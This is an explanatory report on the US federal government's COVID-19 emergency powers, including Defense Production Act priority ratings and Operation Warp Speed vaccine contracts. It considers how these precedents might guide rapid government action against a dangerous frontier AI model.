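# COVID-19 emergency measures as a precedent for fast government action on AI

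## What emergency power meant in the pandemic

The COVID-19 emergency measures were the orders, rules, contracts and laws with which the US federal government responded to the pandemic from January 2020 onward. Most rested on statutes that Congress had passed long before, often with a war or natural disaster in mind. Officials used them to buy vaccines that did not yet exist, halt evictions nationwide and require large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested. The vaccine purchases stood, but the Supreme Court blocked the eviction moratorium and the workplace vaccine rule. The record interests people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) because a government facing a suddenly dangerous AI system would also have to act within days, starting from the laws it already had.

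### Where the power comes from

An American president has no general emergency power. In *Emergency Powers, Real and Imagined*, Goitein (2020) counted at least 178 countries whose constitutions provide for emergency rule, but the US Constitution does not. It mentions only a few crisis powers, such as suspending the right to challenge one's detention in court, and gives them to Congress. President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court struck the seizure down in 1952, holding that a president's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself."

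Since the Constitution offers so little, nearly everything depends on Congress. A declaration of emergency creates no power of its own. It opens particular powers that Congress wrote earlier, each with its own subject and its own limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act* (2020) lists 116 sections of federal law that a presidential declaration of national emergency can activate. (The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, counted 136, partly because it included powers that only Congress can trigger.)

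Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to limit how presidents use these standby powers. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may use such a power "unless and until the President specifies the provisions of law" he is relying on. He must also publish the declaration and report what the emergency costs, and the emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Renewal is easy in practice, and the Congressional Research Service found 34 national emergencies in force in June 2020, some of them decades old. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so opponents would probably need two-thirds of each house. The Act also requires each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency, but neither had done so under that deadline before 2019.

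The Act also does not define "national emergency." Courts have been reluctant to second-guess a president who finds that one exists, according to *Disease Outbreak and National Security*, an article on the legal framework for disasters. The serious legal arguments are therefore about how broadly the individual statute can be read.

### The declarations of early 2020

The government made three declarations in the first weeks, each under a different statute.

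Azar (2020), then the health secretary, signed the earliest declaration on January 31, determining under the Public Health Service Act that a public health emergency had existed since January 27. It allowed emergency grants and contracts, the use of certain health funds, faster temporary hiring, and relief from some of the health department's own deadlines and program rules. Such a declaration lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can extend it.

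On March 13, 2020, President Trump declared a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. The proclamation (Federal Register, 2020) activated one power, which let the health secretary waive certain requirements of Medicare, Medicaid, the children's health insurance program and the federal medical privacy rule. According to *A Public Health Emergency Declaration*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), the secretary can use this power only while both the secretary's declaration of a public health emergency and the president's declaration of an emergency or disaster are in effect.

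On the same day, the president declared an emergency under the Stafford Act, the main disaster relief statute. The declaration made federal assistance available, through the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), for the protective measures that states and territories were taking. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Declarations of Emergency for COVID-19* notes that no president seems to have declared nationwide emergencies under both the Stafford Act and the National Emergencies Act for the same threat before. The Stafford Act also provided money from the Disaster Relief Fund, while the National Emergencies Act has no fund of its own.

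Trump announced that he would "unleash the full power of the federal government," but he started modestly, with a set of health insurance waivers. A president can invoke further powers later under the same declaration. Trump (2020) did so on March 27 with an order that let the government call up military reserves, and in April with another that extended deadlines for certain payments. He also declared major disasters in all 50 states, which no president had done for a single event.

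Several of the best-known measures needed none of these declarations. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the president prioritize government orders, fund production capacity and gather industrial information, is available at any time, and Trump invoked it on March 18. Goitein calls laws like this "pseudo-emergency" powers because Congress meant them for extraordinary situations but did not require anyone to declare one. She includes the immigration provision behind the 2020 travel bans. Outside immigration, she mainly criticizes the president for using his powers too little. He waited weeks to declare an emergency, then left many of the powers this made available unused.

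### Statutes, orders, rules and contracts

Four kinds of legal instrument recur in the pandemic record, and they bind different people.

A statute is a law that Congress passes, normally with the president's signature, and it binds everyone its terms cover. An executive order is a written directive from the president, mostly to officials. Richards (2021) points out in *Executive Orders* that no statute gives presidents a general power to issue these orders. Their legal effect depends on the authority behind them. Without a basis in the Constitution or a statute, a presidential directive can only urge private citizens to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*.

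An agency rule binds the public if a statute gave the agency power to make it, whereas a contract binds only the parties who sign it. Before making a rule, an agency must ordinarily publish a draft and consider comments, which can take months or years. Some statutes let agencies act faster. The workplace vaccine rule, for example, was an emergency temporary standard, a safety rule that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can issue immediately if it finds a grave danger.

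One purchase of ventilators could involve all four. The DPA supplied the power, an executive order delegated it to the health secretary, a departmental rule set out how suppliers had to treat the government's purchase order, and the contract set the number of machines and the price.

### How a measure comes before a court

To sue in federal court, a person or company must show that the measure has caused them a concrete injury or is about to, and that a ruling could remedy it. Landlords who could not evict non-paying tenants met this test, as did employers facing the vaccine rule, but merely thinking either measure unlawful was not enough. Purchase contracts are harder to challenge because the seller agreed to the terms and few outsiders, apart from a losing bidder, can show an injury.

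Challengers usually sue the agency or official who carries out the measure and argue that the statute does not authorize it. The March 13 proclamation ends with a clause stating that it creates no right enforceable against the government. That clause prevents people from claiming benefits under the proclamation, but it does not block a suit arguing that an agency exceeded its statute.

A case can take years to go from trial court to court of appeals to Supreme Court, so the parties often fight first over what happens in the meantime. A stay suspends a rule or a court order. An injunction orders a party, here usually the government, to do or stop doing something. The Supreme Court's *Nken v. Holder*, a 2009 deportation case, is the standard authority on stays. Courts grant them to prevent irreversible harm while they take the time to judge a case carefully. But a stay "is not a matter of right."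 The court asks how likely the applicant is to win and whether the applicant will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, then weighs the harm to others and the public interest.

An interim order rests partly on the judges' prediction of who will win, made quickly and on limited argument. The Supreme Court handles urgent requests for these orders on its emergency docket. In an emergency, an interim order can have nearly the same effect as a final judgment, because a temporary measure may expire, or the agency may withdraw it, before the final judgment arrives. OSHA withdrew its workplace vaccine rule within weeks of the Supreme Court's stay.

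### Five kinds of measure

By what the government actually did, the pandemic measures fall into five groups:

- Buying: Operation Warp Speed, a partnership of the health and defense departments, contracted for hundreds of millions of vaccine doses before regulators had authorized any vaccine.
- Commanding: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ordered landlords to stop evicting tenants who could not pay.
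- Attaching conditions to money: the health department required hospitals and nursing homes that take Medicare or Medicaid payments to have their staff vaccinated.
- Removing legal obstacles: the health secretary shielded the makers of vaccines from most lawsuits.
- Passing new law: Congress enacted the CARES Act, a relief package of about $2 trillion.

These categories overlap. A priority-rated order under the Defense Production Act, for example, is a purchase that the supplier may not refuse, so it is partly buying and partly commanding.

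### One week to act on an AI model

Congress has passed no law for an AI emergency. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) concluded that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models, the most capable models of their time, would almost certainly need new legislation, and they looked for older laws that might serve until then. Little had changed in Congress by September 2026, when Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a legislature without consensus and a president opposed to regulation. Later that month the White House announced an executive order and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working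 with AI companies over regulating them.

Suppose a company releases a model on a Monday, and by Wednesday testers have shown that it can break into hospital and power company networks for anyone who asks. What could the government do by the following Monday?

Declaring an emergency would not achieve much. The public health statute covers disease and its effects. The Stafford Act could pay for help to places hit by an attack, but it gives the government no power over the developer. Declaring a national emergency could allow the government to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual basis for sanctions, which requires a threat with its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States." Bullock and colleagues considered this Act promising. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, thought that using it to make American companies submit models for review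 would stretch the law further than courts would accept. The Act's wording favors Ball and Frazier's view when both the model and the company are American.

The government can still command an AI company to act, and it has already done so. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The department did not publish its legal basis, which was most likely export control law. Under that law, officials can privately inform a company that it needs a license, with immediate effect and no public comment. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) traces that authority to activities that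 may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction.

So a week is ample time for a command, though it is less certain that this one would hold up. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an "export", and the House had passed a bill that January to extend the law to remote access. The shutdown was worldwide partly because Anthropic's systems couldn't verify nationality. A company that could might have kept serving Americans, including criminals. And if a developer has already published a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, a letter can't recall the copies.

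In June, the administration and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic maintained that a tester had found a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and which other public models shared. Public access to one of the models returned after 18 days. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a trusted, standard process for judging such risks, which leaves officials with blunt tools.

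The government could also start buying protection for the targets within the week, though this would leave the model running. Ball and Frazier point to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose director can draw on a response fund once a specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently. The fund can pay for finding and repairing weaknesses in public and private networks. They were discussing an unreleased model, but the case for using the fund is, if anything, easier to make once a model is out.

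Conditions on government money look too slow. Agencies could refuse new business to a developer that kept the model available, but rewriting existing contracts takes longer than a week, and a developer with enough private customers might accept the loss. Removing legal obstacles would help a little. Rival companies may hesitate to coordinate their defenses because they fear antitrust law, but the DPA has a provision for such voluntary arrangements.

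The remaining option is a new law. The CARES Act became law two weeks after the March 13 declarations, so even that pace would miss the deadline unless Congress had a text ready. Such texts now exist. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) covers a bill House members proposed in July 2026 to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader bills that existed by early December. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none has passed. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to allowing the government to act within a week, because the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as it became law. Most of its other provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

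## How priority-rated orders worked for masks and vaccines

A priority-rated order is a government order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) that a supplier must accept, within limits, and fill before its unrated orders. During the pandemic, federal agencies used these orders to get masks, ventilators, syringes and vaccines ahead of other customers. Those customers had to wait, including a company that sold the only approved drug for an eye disease that can cause blindness.

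### The Act behind the orders

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 to supply the military during the Korean War. The original Act had seven titles, which let the president requisition property, cap prices and wages, and settle labor disputes, among other things. Congress let four of the seven expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Of the remaining three, Title I lets the president put government orders first and allocate scarce materials. Title III lets him fund expanded production through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and commitments to buy. Title VII contains various other provisions, including the power to gather information from industry and some antitrust protection for competitors that cooperate.

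All of these powers must serve "national defense", a term whose definition Congress had widened long before 2020. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. Its *Agencies Are Taking Steps to Improve Future Use of Defense Production Act* (2021) explains that the term now covers emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act and the protection of critical infrastructure. Agencies could therefore use the Act for medical goods such as hospital masks without straining its wording, although they told GAO that they had never used it so heavily for such goods.

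Title I expires unless Congress renews it. Most of the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and again in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it twice, the second time to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A bill pending in August 2026 would add five years but also set specific conditions for using Title I, according to the Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. A few provisions never expire, including the shield against lawsuits and the antitrust protection.

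### From the president to the factory

The president has the power to rate orders and has delegated it by type of product. Under a 2012 executive order, the health secretary handles health resources, the energy secretary handles energy, and the commerce secretary handles whatever no other department covers. An agency can rate an order only for a program that a designated secretary has found, in writing, to be necessary or appropriate for national defense. For most civilian emergencies, the secretary of homeland security makes that finding.

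Two executive orders in March 2020 adapted this arrangement to the pandemic. The first required the health secretary to set nationwide priorities for all health and medical resources. The second extended DPA powers to the secretary of homeland security, whose department includes FEMA. In May, FEMA's *Emergency Management Priorities and Allocations System* (2020) set out the agency's own rating rules, which drew heavily on the commerce and health departments' existing rules.

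The health department's rules, reissued in 2024, are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Health Resources Priorities and Allocations System* (2024). On the main points, they match the 2020 rules that *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022) describes. A rated order must contain a rating code, a specific delivery date, an authorized signature and a statement certifying it for national defense use. "Immediately" and "as soon as possible" do not count as delivery dates.

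The code shows which of two ranks the order has. A DO order goes ahead of unrated orders, and a DX order goes ahead of both. DX ratings are rare. In 2018 only 13 Defense Department programs had one, including the Minuteman III nuclear missile and Air Force One. The COVID-19 vaccine contracts were rated DO. The health secretary has since let an assistant secretary approve DO ratings but kept the power to approve DX ratings for himself, according to ASPR's *Title I*. His department can also issue a directive, an instruction to a particular company that outranks every rated order.

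A factory with a priority-rated order has to delay unrated orders only if it can't otherwise meet the rated order's delivery date. In that case, it must delay them even if that means diverting goods that are ready to ship.

A company with a rated order must also put the same rating on its own orders for the materials and services it needs to fill that order, and its suppliers must do the same with theirs. The government therefore does not have to map a supply chain before it acts. No one may use a rating to get more than the order requires, or to get it sooner than required, and using a rating to buy production equipment requires separate permission.

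Operation Warp Speed found that making priority ratings work took a lot of effort. *Defense Production Act is shot in the arm for Warp Speed's mission*, a December 2020 article from the military's own news service, DVIDS, quotes the program's manufacturing lead, Navy Captain Brian Durant. He trained companies in the rules and often explained them to suppliers, including, when necessary, the maker of a custom screw for a machine in the plant. The program's lawyer, Gregory Gillette, complained about the belief that once the government approves a rating, "everything magically runs itself."

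Finally, a supplier may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, or impose different terms. The government therefore pays nothing extra for priority, and neither do companies that pass its rating on to their own suppliers.

### What a supplier can refuse

A supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. In an emergency the government can demand an answer sooner, in as little as six hours if a disaster has already happened.

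A supplier must reject a rated order that it cannot fill by the stated date, and must offer the earliest date it can manage. It cannot refuse just because it has promised the capacity to a customer with an unrated order. It must also reject a DO order if filling it on time would delay a rated order it has already accepted.

Other refusals are optional. A supplier can turn down a rated order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. It can also refuse to sell an item that it makes only for its own use, but if it has sold some in the past two years, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity it sold.

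Bown reads the two-year limit more broadly, as a cap on what any firm must supply. He concludes that the government could have done little to boost global supply in 2021 by forcing Pfizer and Moderna to make more vaccine. The text seems to tie the limit to goods made for the supplier's own use, so it may not have covered the vaccines both companies were selling. His conclusion probably holds anyway, because Title I redirects existing factory capacity without adding to it, and a company has to reject an order it can't fill on time.

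Willfully breaking the rules is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would be too small to deter a large drug company, though the threat of prison might deter its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. A supplier can ask the health department for an exception if an order causes it exceptional hardship, but must ordinarily keep complying while it waits.

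Under the U.S. Code, nobody is liable for damages for an act that results from complying with a Defense Production Act order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A manufacturer can therefore fill a rated order without first working out whether it is lawful. Whether this protection covers claims by people injured by the product is less clear. *Defending the Producers*, an article on compelled manufacturing, argues that it should, but acknowledges that others read the statute differently.

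### A vaccine order displaces an eye drug

The protection leaves displaced customers, such as Horizon Therapeutics, with nothing. In January 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Horizon's drug Tepezza, the first for thyroid eye disease, an autoimmune condition that makes the eyes bulge and causes double vision. Horizon hired Catalent, a contract manufacturer, to put the drug into vials at a plant in Indiana, and had guaranteed production slots there for December 2020.

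Moderna had also hired Catalent's Indiana operation to fill vials with its COVID-19 vaccine. Moderna's government contract received a DO rating on September 8, 2020, which Moderna had to pass on to its suppliers. Horizon's contract had no rating. When Catalent could not serve both companies, the rules required it to put Moderna's order first, so it canceled Horizon's December slots.

In December 2020, Fierce Pharma's *Horizon faces Tepezza disruptions as manufacturer Catalent tapped for Warp Speed* said it was unclear which vaccine had caused the disruptions. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2021) identified it as Moderna's the following March.

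About 2,000 people taking Tepezza may have gone without it for more than four months, according to *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*, an article from the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP news service. One of them, Vicki Grant, had received six of her eight doses. By the end of March her vision was blurring again and she had stopped driving on freeways. The drug's maker, Horizon Therapeutics, also postponed three studies of it, including a safety study required by the FDA, according to the company's annual report for 2020 (*Form 10-K*).

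The shortage ended because each production slot began to yield more vials, not because vaccine production gave up any slots. On March 30, 2021, Horizon Therapeutics announced that the FDA had approved larger batches and that supplies would resume in April. The company soon recovered, and Tepezza's sales doubled from $820 million in 2020 to $1.66 billion in 2021. Most of the lasting harm probably fell on patients, who had no contract and no part in the decision.

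Most people would accept this trade in the winter of 2020–21. Even one of Tepezza's developers, the physician Terry Smith, told CIDRAP that the need to act was understandable. But Bown notes that nobody knows how many contracts the ratings broke. Horizon's loss is well documented partly because the company had to report it to investors, which smaller private companies would not have had to do.

### Masks: what ratings did and what money did

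GAO counted 73 priority ratings on pandemic contracts and orders from March 2020 to September 2021. The ratings first went to masks and ventilators, then shifted to vaccines, treatments and tests.

| Type of supply | March–June 2020 | July–December 2020 | January–September 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical supplies (such as masks and ventilators) | 22 | 3 | 0 | 25 |
| Vaccine supplies (such as syringes and vials) | 3 | 9 | 8 | 20 |
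| Vaccines and treatments | 0 | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Tests and related supplies | 0 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 25 | 33 | 15 | 73 |

The Defense Department places roughly 300,000 rated orders in an ordinary year, far more than the 73 counted for the pandemic. But that count understates the reach of the pandemic ratings because it leaves out the orders that companies placed with their own suppliers under the same ratings. A single vaccine contract could put ratings on purchases of glass, filters, chemicals and factory time.

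The health department and FEMA put priority ratings on orders for more than 800 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter out fine particles. The ratings moved these orders ahead of others, so the figure doesn't measure how many additional masks were made. Some uses of the Defense Production Act only changed where masks went. Bown notes, for example, that in April 2020 the government invoked the Act to make the manufacturer 3M ship 167 million masks to the United States from its factories in China.

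American production of N95 masks rose from about 46 million a month in March 2020 to 281 million a month by the following spring. GAO attributes the increase partly to additional investments by the manufacturers and partly to four projects that the government helped to fund. Those projects added more than 50 million masks a month, roughly a fifth of the rise. Priority ratings may have helped these factories get materials, but GAO does not estimate how much of the extra output resulted from the ratings.

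Only a small part of the government's spending to expand production relied on the DPA. By September 2021 the Defense Department reported investing about $3.1 billion in 60 projects to expand domestic production of medical supplies. More than half of the money went to testing materials and nearly a third to protective equipment. Only six of the projects, worth about $200 million, used Title III of the DPA. The other 54 had similar goals but relied on other legal authority. The DPA therefore should not be credited with the whole expansion, although people often used "the DPA" as shorthand for all of it.

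The CARES Act gave the Department of Defense $1 billion for pandemic-related purchases under the Defense Production Act (DPA). The department spent about $200 million on medical supplies, put $100 million into a loan program, and used the rest to help defense suppliers in financial distress.

Funding also took longer to work than ratings did. Only 19 of the 60 projects had reached their agreed production rate by September 2021, and the department expected the last 12 to take until as late as September 2024. N95 masks were a favorable case because the United States already had factories making them for construction and mining, which could switch to supplying hospitals. But the country made almost no nitrile gloves. The government signed up ten glove projects between May and September 2021, more than a year after the shortage began, and expected their full output only in 2024. Ratings could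 not have produced American gloves in the meantime, because the country had almost no manufacturers to fill the orders.

Most of the companies GAO consulted said priority ratings had sped up deliveries. One mask maker used rated orders to secure the fabric it needed to meet its contract date. Five of six companies that received money for expansion said it let them grow faster than they could have alone, and three said they would not have invested without it.

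This testimony is useful but limited. GAO interviewed six companies and received written answers from six vaccine makers, and it warns that the sample does not represent the whole industry. All of them had rated contracts, government funding or both. GAO did not set out to interview the customers who lost their place in line, who might have described the ratings differently.

### When everyone is first in line

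Ratings rank orders, so they help less when many competing orders have the same rank. This happened with meltblown fabric, which is used in both N95 masks and ventilators. The government had rated several contracts for each product. A health department official told GAO that more than ten companies with ratings were trying to get the fabric at the same time.

When orders have equal rank, the rules give priority to the one with the earliest delivery date, or to the one that arrived first if the dates are the same. Factories can apply this rule easily, but it doesn't account for which product would save more lives. Officials ended up working with the companies to find other suppliers and other ways to make the fabric. Agencies then began meeting to discuss such conflicts in advance, and the health department drew up a template for judging how a new rating would affect other contracts.

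The conflicts also extended beyond masks. One vaccine maker told GAO that ratings could limit supplies for other lifesaving medicines, such as the seasonal flu vaccine. Agencies worried that rating liquid oxygen for hospitals would take it from water treatment plants and space launches. Resin was another concern because syringes and fire hoses both contain it, and storms had cut production in Texas and Louisiana. In each case, the agency placing the order could easily see the benefit, but the harm fell outside its own field.

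Few people in government knew how to use the Defense Production Act (DPA). FEMA's DPA office had four full-time employees when the pandemic began. Another 26 federal employees joined them, but many had to be trained in the Act. The health department's contracting staff also had little experience with it and relied on the Defense Department to carry out their expansion projects. GAO had warned as early as 2008 that some civilian agencies had no system for rating orders, and had advised them to consider approving likely programs and placing ratings before an emergency. By 2020 these agencies had written rules, but they still had too few people who could use them.

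By October 2021 FEMA had identified ten employees who could reinforce its Defense Production Act office in a future emergency. The health department agreed with GAO in 2020 that it should set out how it would use the Act to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, but a year later it still had not decided how. In *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act in the Era of Defense Mobilization*, Cecire (2025) concludes that the government used the Act inconsistently and with uneven coordination, which confused state and local officials. He adds that reports of federal intervention in states' own supply chains caused controversy.

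Title VII of the Defense Production Act allows competitors to coordinate through voluntary agreements. FEMA set one up on August 17, 2020, five months after the national emergency began. The agreement brought together manufacturers, distributors and officials, and its five working groups covered protective equipment, medical devices, test kits, drugs and medical gases.

The agreement was due to run through 2025. Its first product, which FEMA published on December 8, was a plan for sharing data on protective equipment and coordinating its distribution. By then agencies had placed all 25 of their ratings for masks, ventilators and similar supplies. FEMA officials told GAO that they could now set up another agreement faster, which seems plausible and is probably the main benefit of this one.

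### Vaccines: a fast start and a slow finish

Vaccines provide the strongest case for priority ratings. In February 2021 the United States became the first economy outside China to make 100 million doses available, and by the end of April it had made more than 250 million available. Bown partly credits the rated contracts and the government's willingness to pay for factories before trials had finished.

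The effect of the priority ratings is hard to isolate. Pfizer is the closest comparison, because it refused a rated contract in July 2020 and got a DO rating only on December 22, after its chief executive had asked for help obtaining materials. By the end of February 2021, Pfizer's American plants had supplied 48 million doses, and Moderna's supply chain, rated since September 2020, had supplied 55 million.

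Pfizer's own factories may explain why it did nearly as well without a rating for most of the preparation period. Moderna had no experience of commercial manufacturing and needed space in other companies' plants. Bown suggests that Pfizer may have run short of materials because its rated competitors had first claim on them. If so, the ratings helped some vaccines partly by holding back another that worked just as well. No study has compared the same supply chain with and without ratings, so any estimate of their effect is a guess.

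Total vaccine production in the European Union overtook that of the United States in May 2021, and India's did in June. By the end of 2021, European plants had made more than 2.5 billion doses, India 1.6 billion, and the United States about 1 billion. These estimates are based on deliveries and mostly leave out China.

Ratings explain only part of this. Emergent BioSolutions' Maryland factory, which made two of the vaccines, shut for four months because of poor manufacturing practices. Pfizer and Moderna added most of their new capacity in Europe, and neither had much commercial reason to build factories that would stand idle after the pandemic. The government also let companies use ratings only for its own orders. It soon had enough doses for Americans, and ratings could then do little for the countries still waiting for vaccines.

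Bown argues that ratings may have worsened the shortage of materials. Vaccine makers needed specialized supplies such as filters and the disposable bags that line large fermentation tanks. A shortage normally raises prices, which encourages suppliers to expand. But vaccine makers had to pass their ratings along to these suppliers, who could not charge extra for rated orders. Suppliers who expected prices to stay too low for long had less reason to invest in new production lines.

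He offers this as a possibility and has no direct measurement of it. The rule also seems somewhat looser than the argument needs. It forbids charging more for rated orders than for comparable unrated ones, so a supplier could apparently still raise its prices for everybody. There were also other causes. Demand jumped for products that few companies could make, and suppliers knew it would fall again after the pandemic. AstraZeneca's strategy of using the same equipment in all its partner factories concentrated demand further.

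Still, the practical advice does not depend on how strong the price effect was. Bown thinks the government should have paid suppliers of materials to expand, as it paid vaccine makers. It did this for vials and syringes, which were easy to identify. It also gave $32 million in October 2020 to Cytiva, which supplied many of the vaccine makers, but he considers that too little. Officials could not easily have done better, because nobody had made these vaccines on a commercial scale and it was unclear which materials would run out.

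The shortages eventually became a diplomatic problem. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, a huge vaccine maker that depended on American materials, accused the United States of an export embargo, and President Macron of France made a similar charge. Bown calls this wrong, since there was no ban on exports, but foreign factories did have to wait behind rated American orders. The political pressure helped persuade the U.S. government to remove the ratings from the AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi contracts on June 4, 2021. The FDA had not authorized any of those three vaccines, yet for months they had priority for supplies over foreign factories whose vaccines were already in use.

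## How Operation Warp Speed bought vaccines before they existed

A priority rating could get a vaccine maker its materials ahead of other buyers, but it gave companies no reason to build production lines for a product that might fail. Operation Warp Speed, which the health and defense departments announced in May 2020, gave them one by paying for the lines and promising to buy the doses. By March 2021 the two departments had committed at least $20 billion, mostly to six companies, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). That is about one percent of the cost of the CARES Act.

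### Paying before the results were in

Vaccine development usually takes ten years or more, partly because companies wait for trial results before investing in large-scale production. Warp Speed paid companies to expand production while the trials were still running. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) calls this "at-risk" investment, because the government was paying for vaccines that might prove unsafe or ineffective. If a trial failed, taxpayers would bear most of the loss.

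The government also backed six vaccine candidates at once, spread over three technologies so that a flaw in one would not end the whole program. Pfizer and Moderna used messenger RNA, which carries genetic instructions for a piece of the virus. Janssen (part of Johnson & Johnson) and AstraZeneca used a harmless virus as the carrier, and Novavax and Sanofi used a protein. Law360's *Pfizer Inks $1.95B Deal To Provide COVID-19 Vaccine Doses* quotes Health Secretary Azar describing the aim as "at least one safe, effective vaccine" by the end of 2020. Any candidate could fail. In January 2021, Merck gave up on one that the health department had funded outside Warp Speed, because it did not protect people well enough.

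| Company | First production award, for 100 million doses | Type of agreement | When the government paid | FDA authorization by late March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion, July 2020 | Other transaction, through a consortium | On delivery, after authorization | December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | $1.2 billion plus a bonus, August 2020 | Ordinary contract | Partly at milestones | December 18, 2020 |
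| Janssen | $1.0 billion, August 2020 | Other transaction, through a consortium | At milestones | February 27, 2021 |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion, July 2020 | Other transaction, through a consortium | At milestones | None |
| Sanofi | $1.8 billion, July 2020 | Other transaction, through a consortium | At milestones | None |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion, October 2020 | Other transaction, directly with the Army | At milestones | None |

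By April 2021 the government had ordered 1.2 billion doses. It expected the three authorized vaccines to cover 287 million people by the end of May, more than the country's 265 million adults. The other 500 million doses were from three companies whose vaccines had not yet been authorized, and they had no firm delivery date. In hindsight the government could have skipped those three companies, but in July 2020 nobody knew which ones it could skip.

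### Moderna's contract: half the price early

Moderna's agreement shows how the government took on the risk. The Army signed it for both departments in August 2020, and the health department later published a redacted version (HHS, 2020).

Moderna's contract set a price of $12.25 a dose for 100 million doses, or $1.225 billion. Moderna would earn another $3.00 a dose, up to $300 million, if the FDA authorized or licensed the vaccine by January 31, 2021. That brought the potential total to $1.525 billion. The FDA authorized the vaccine six weeks before the deadline, so Moderna qualified for the bonus. The bonus gave the company a reason to hurry, but the FDA, a separate agency, decided whether the vaccine was good enough.

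Moderna could bill for four milestone payments without waiting for that decision. The payments totaled $601.4 million, about half the base price. The government recovered these advances by deducting from what it owed for each delivery.

If Moderna's vaccine failed to win authorization, the government could end the contract "for convenience". Agencies normally use this kind of termination when the supplier has done nothing wrong, and it entitles the supplier to claim a settlement for its work. If Moderna had defaulted by not doing the job, it would have had to repay the advances it had not yet worked off. The government therefore took on much of the risk that the science would not work, but left Moderna responsible for its own poor performance.

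The contract also gave the government four options, each for another 100 million doses at $16.50 a dose. Moderna had to sell at that price if the government chose to buy, even after the trials succeeded and countries around the world wanted the vaccine. The government used the first option on December 11, a week before the authorization, and another in February.

### Pfizer's agreement: nothing until delivery

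Pfizer wanted less help from the government and accepted less supervision. In July 2020, it agreed to supply 100 million doses at $19.50 each. The government would pay as doses arrived, but only after the FDA had authorized or licensed the vaccine. If Pfizer stopped development because of poor safety or efficacy data, the government could end the agreement and owe nothing.

Moderna's first 100 million doses cost taxpayers at least as much as Pfizer's when development funding is included. Pfizer's price per dose was higher, but the health department had given Moderna $430 million in April 2020 for trials and other development work. The government paid for risk either way, directly to Moderna or through a higher price to Pfizer.

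Pfizer gave up early money and, at first, the priority rating in exchange for less government involvement. The other five companies let federal officials into their manufacturing facilities to watch production and spot problems, but Pfizer's agreement had no such provision. The Defense Department also failed to get the right to have another manufacturer make Pfizer's vaccine if the company abandoned it, a right the other five granted for theirs. Officials told GAO they had little to bargain with because the government had not paid for the development of Pfizer's vaccine.

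Pfizer's vaccine was the first to win authorization, so the lost oversight may have done little harm, but that was partly luck. If Pfizer's production had gone badly, officials would probably have found out later than they would have at Moderna, and could have done less about it.

### Agreements outside the procurement rules

The government bought most of the first doses through other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most federal procurement rules. Congress first allowed them in the late 1950s, for NASA. An agency needs specific permission from Congress to use them, which it doesn't need for an ordinary procurement contract.

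Ordinary contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long set of rules on competition, pricing, accounting and conduct. Moderna's contract was one of these, and it includes dozens of standard clauses on subjects such as audits, cost data, whistleblowers, human trafficking, the reporting of executives' pay and the ownership of inventions. In an other transaction agreement, the two sides can start from what GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) calls a "blank sheet of paper". They can include any of these protections, but most are not automatic. This attracts companies that do not want to set up special accounting for the government or risk losing control of their patents.

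The health department could use such agreements only for advanced research and development. The Defense Department could also use them for prototypes and production, which is one reason the Army signed the vaccine deals. Another is that the health department had too few contracting staff.

The Defense Department's power came from a section of Title 10 of the U.S. Code on prototype projects. A project had to be relevant to the effectiveness of the armed forces or their equipment, and it had to meet at least one of several conditions, such as significant participation by a "nontraditional" defense contractor.

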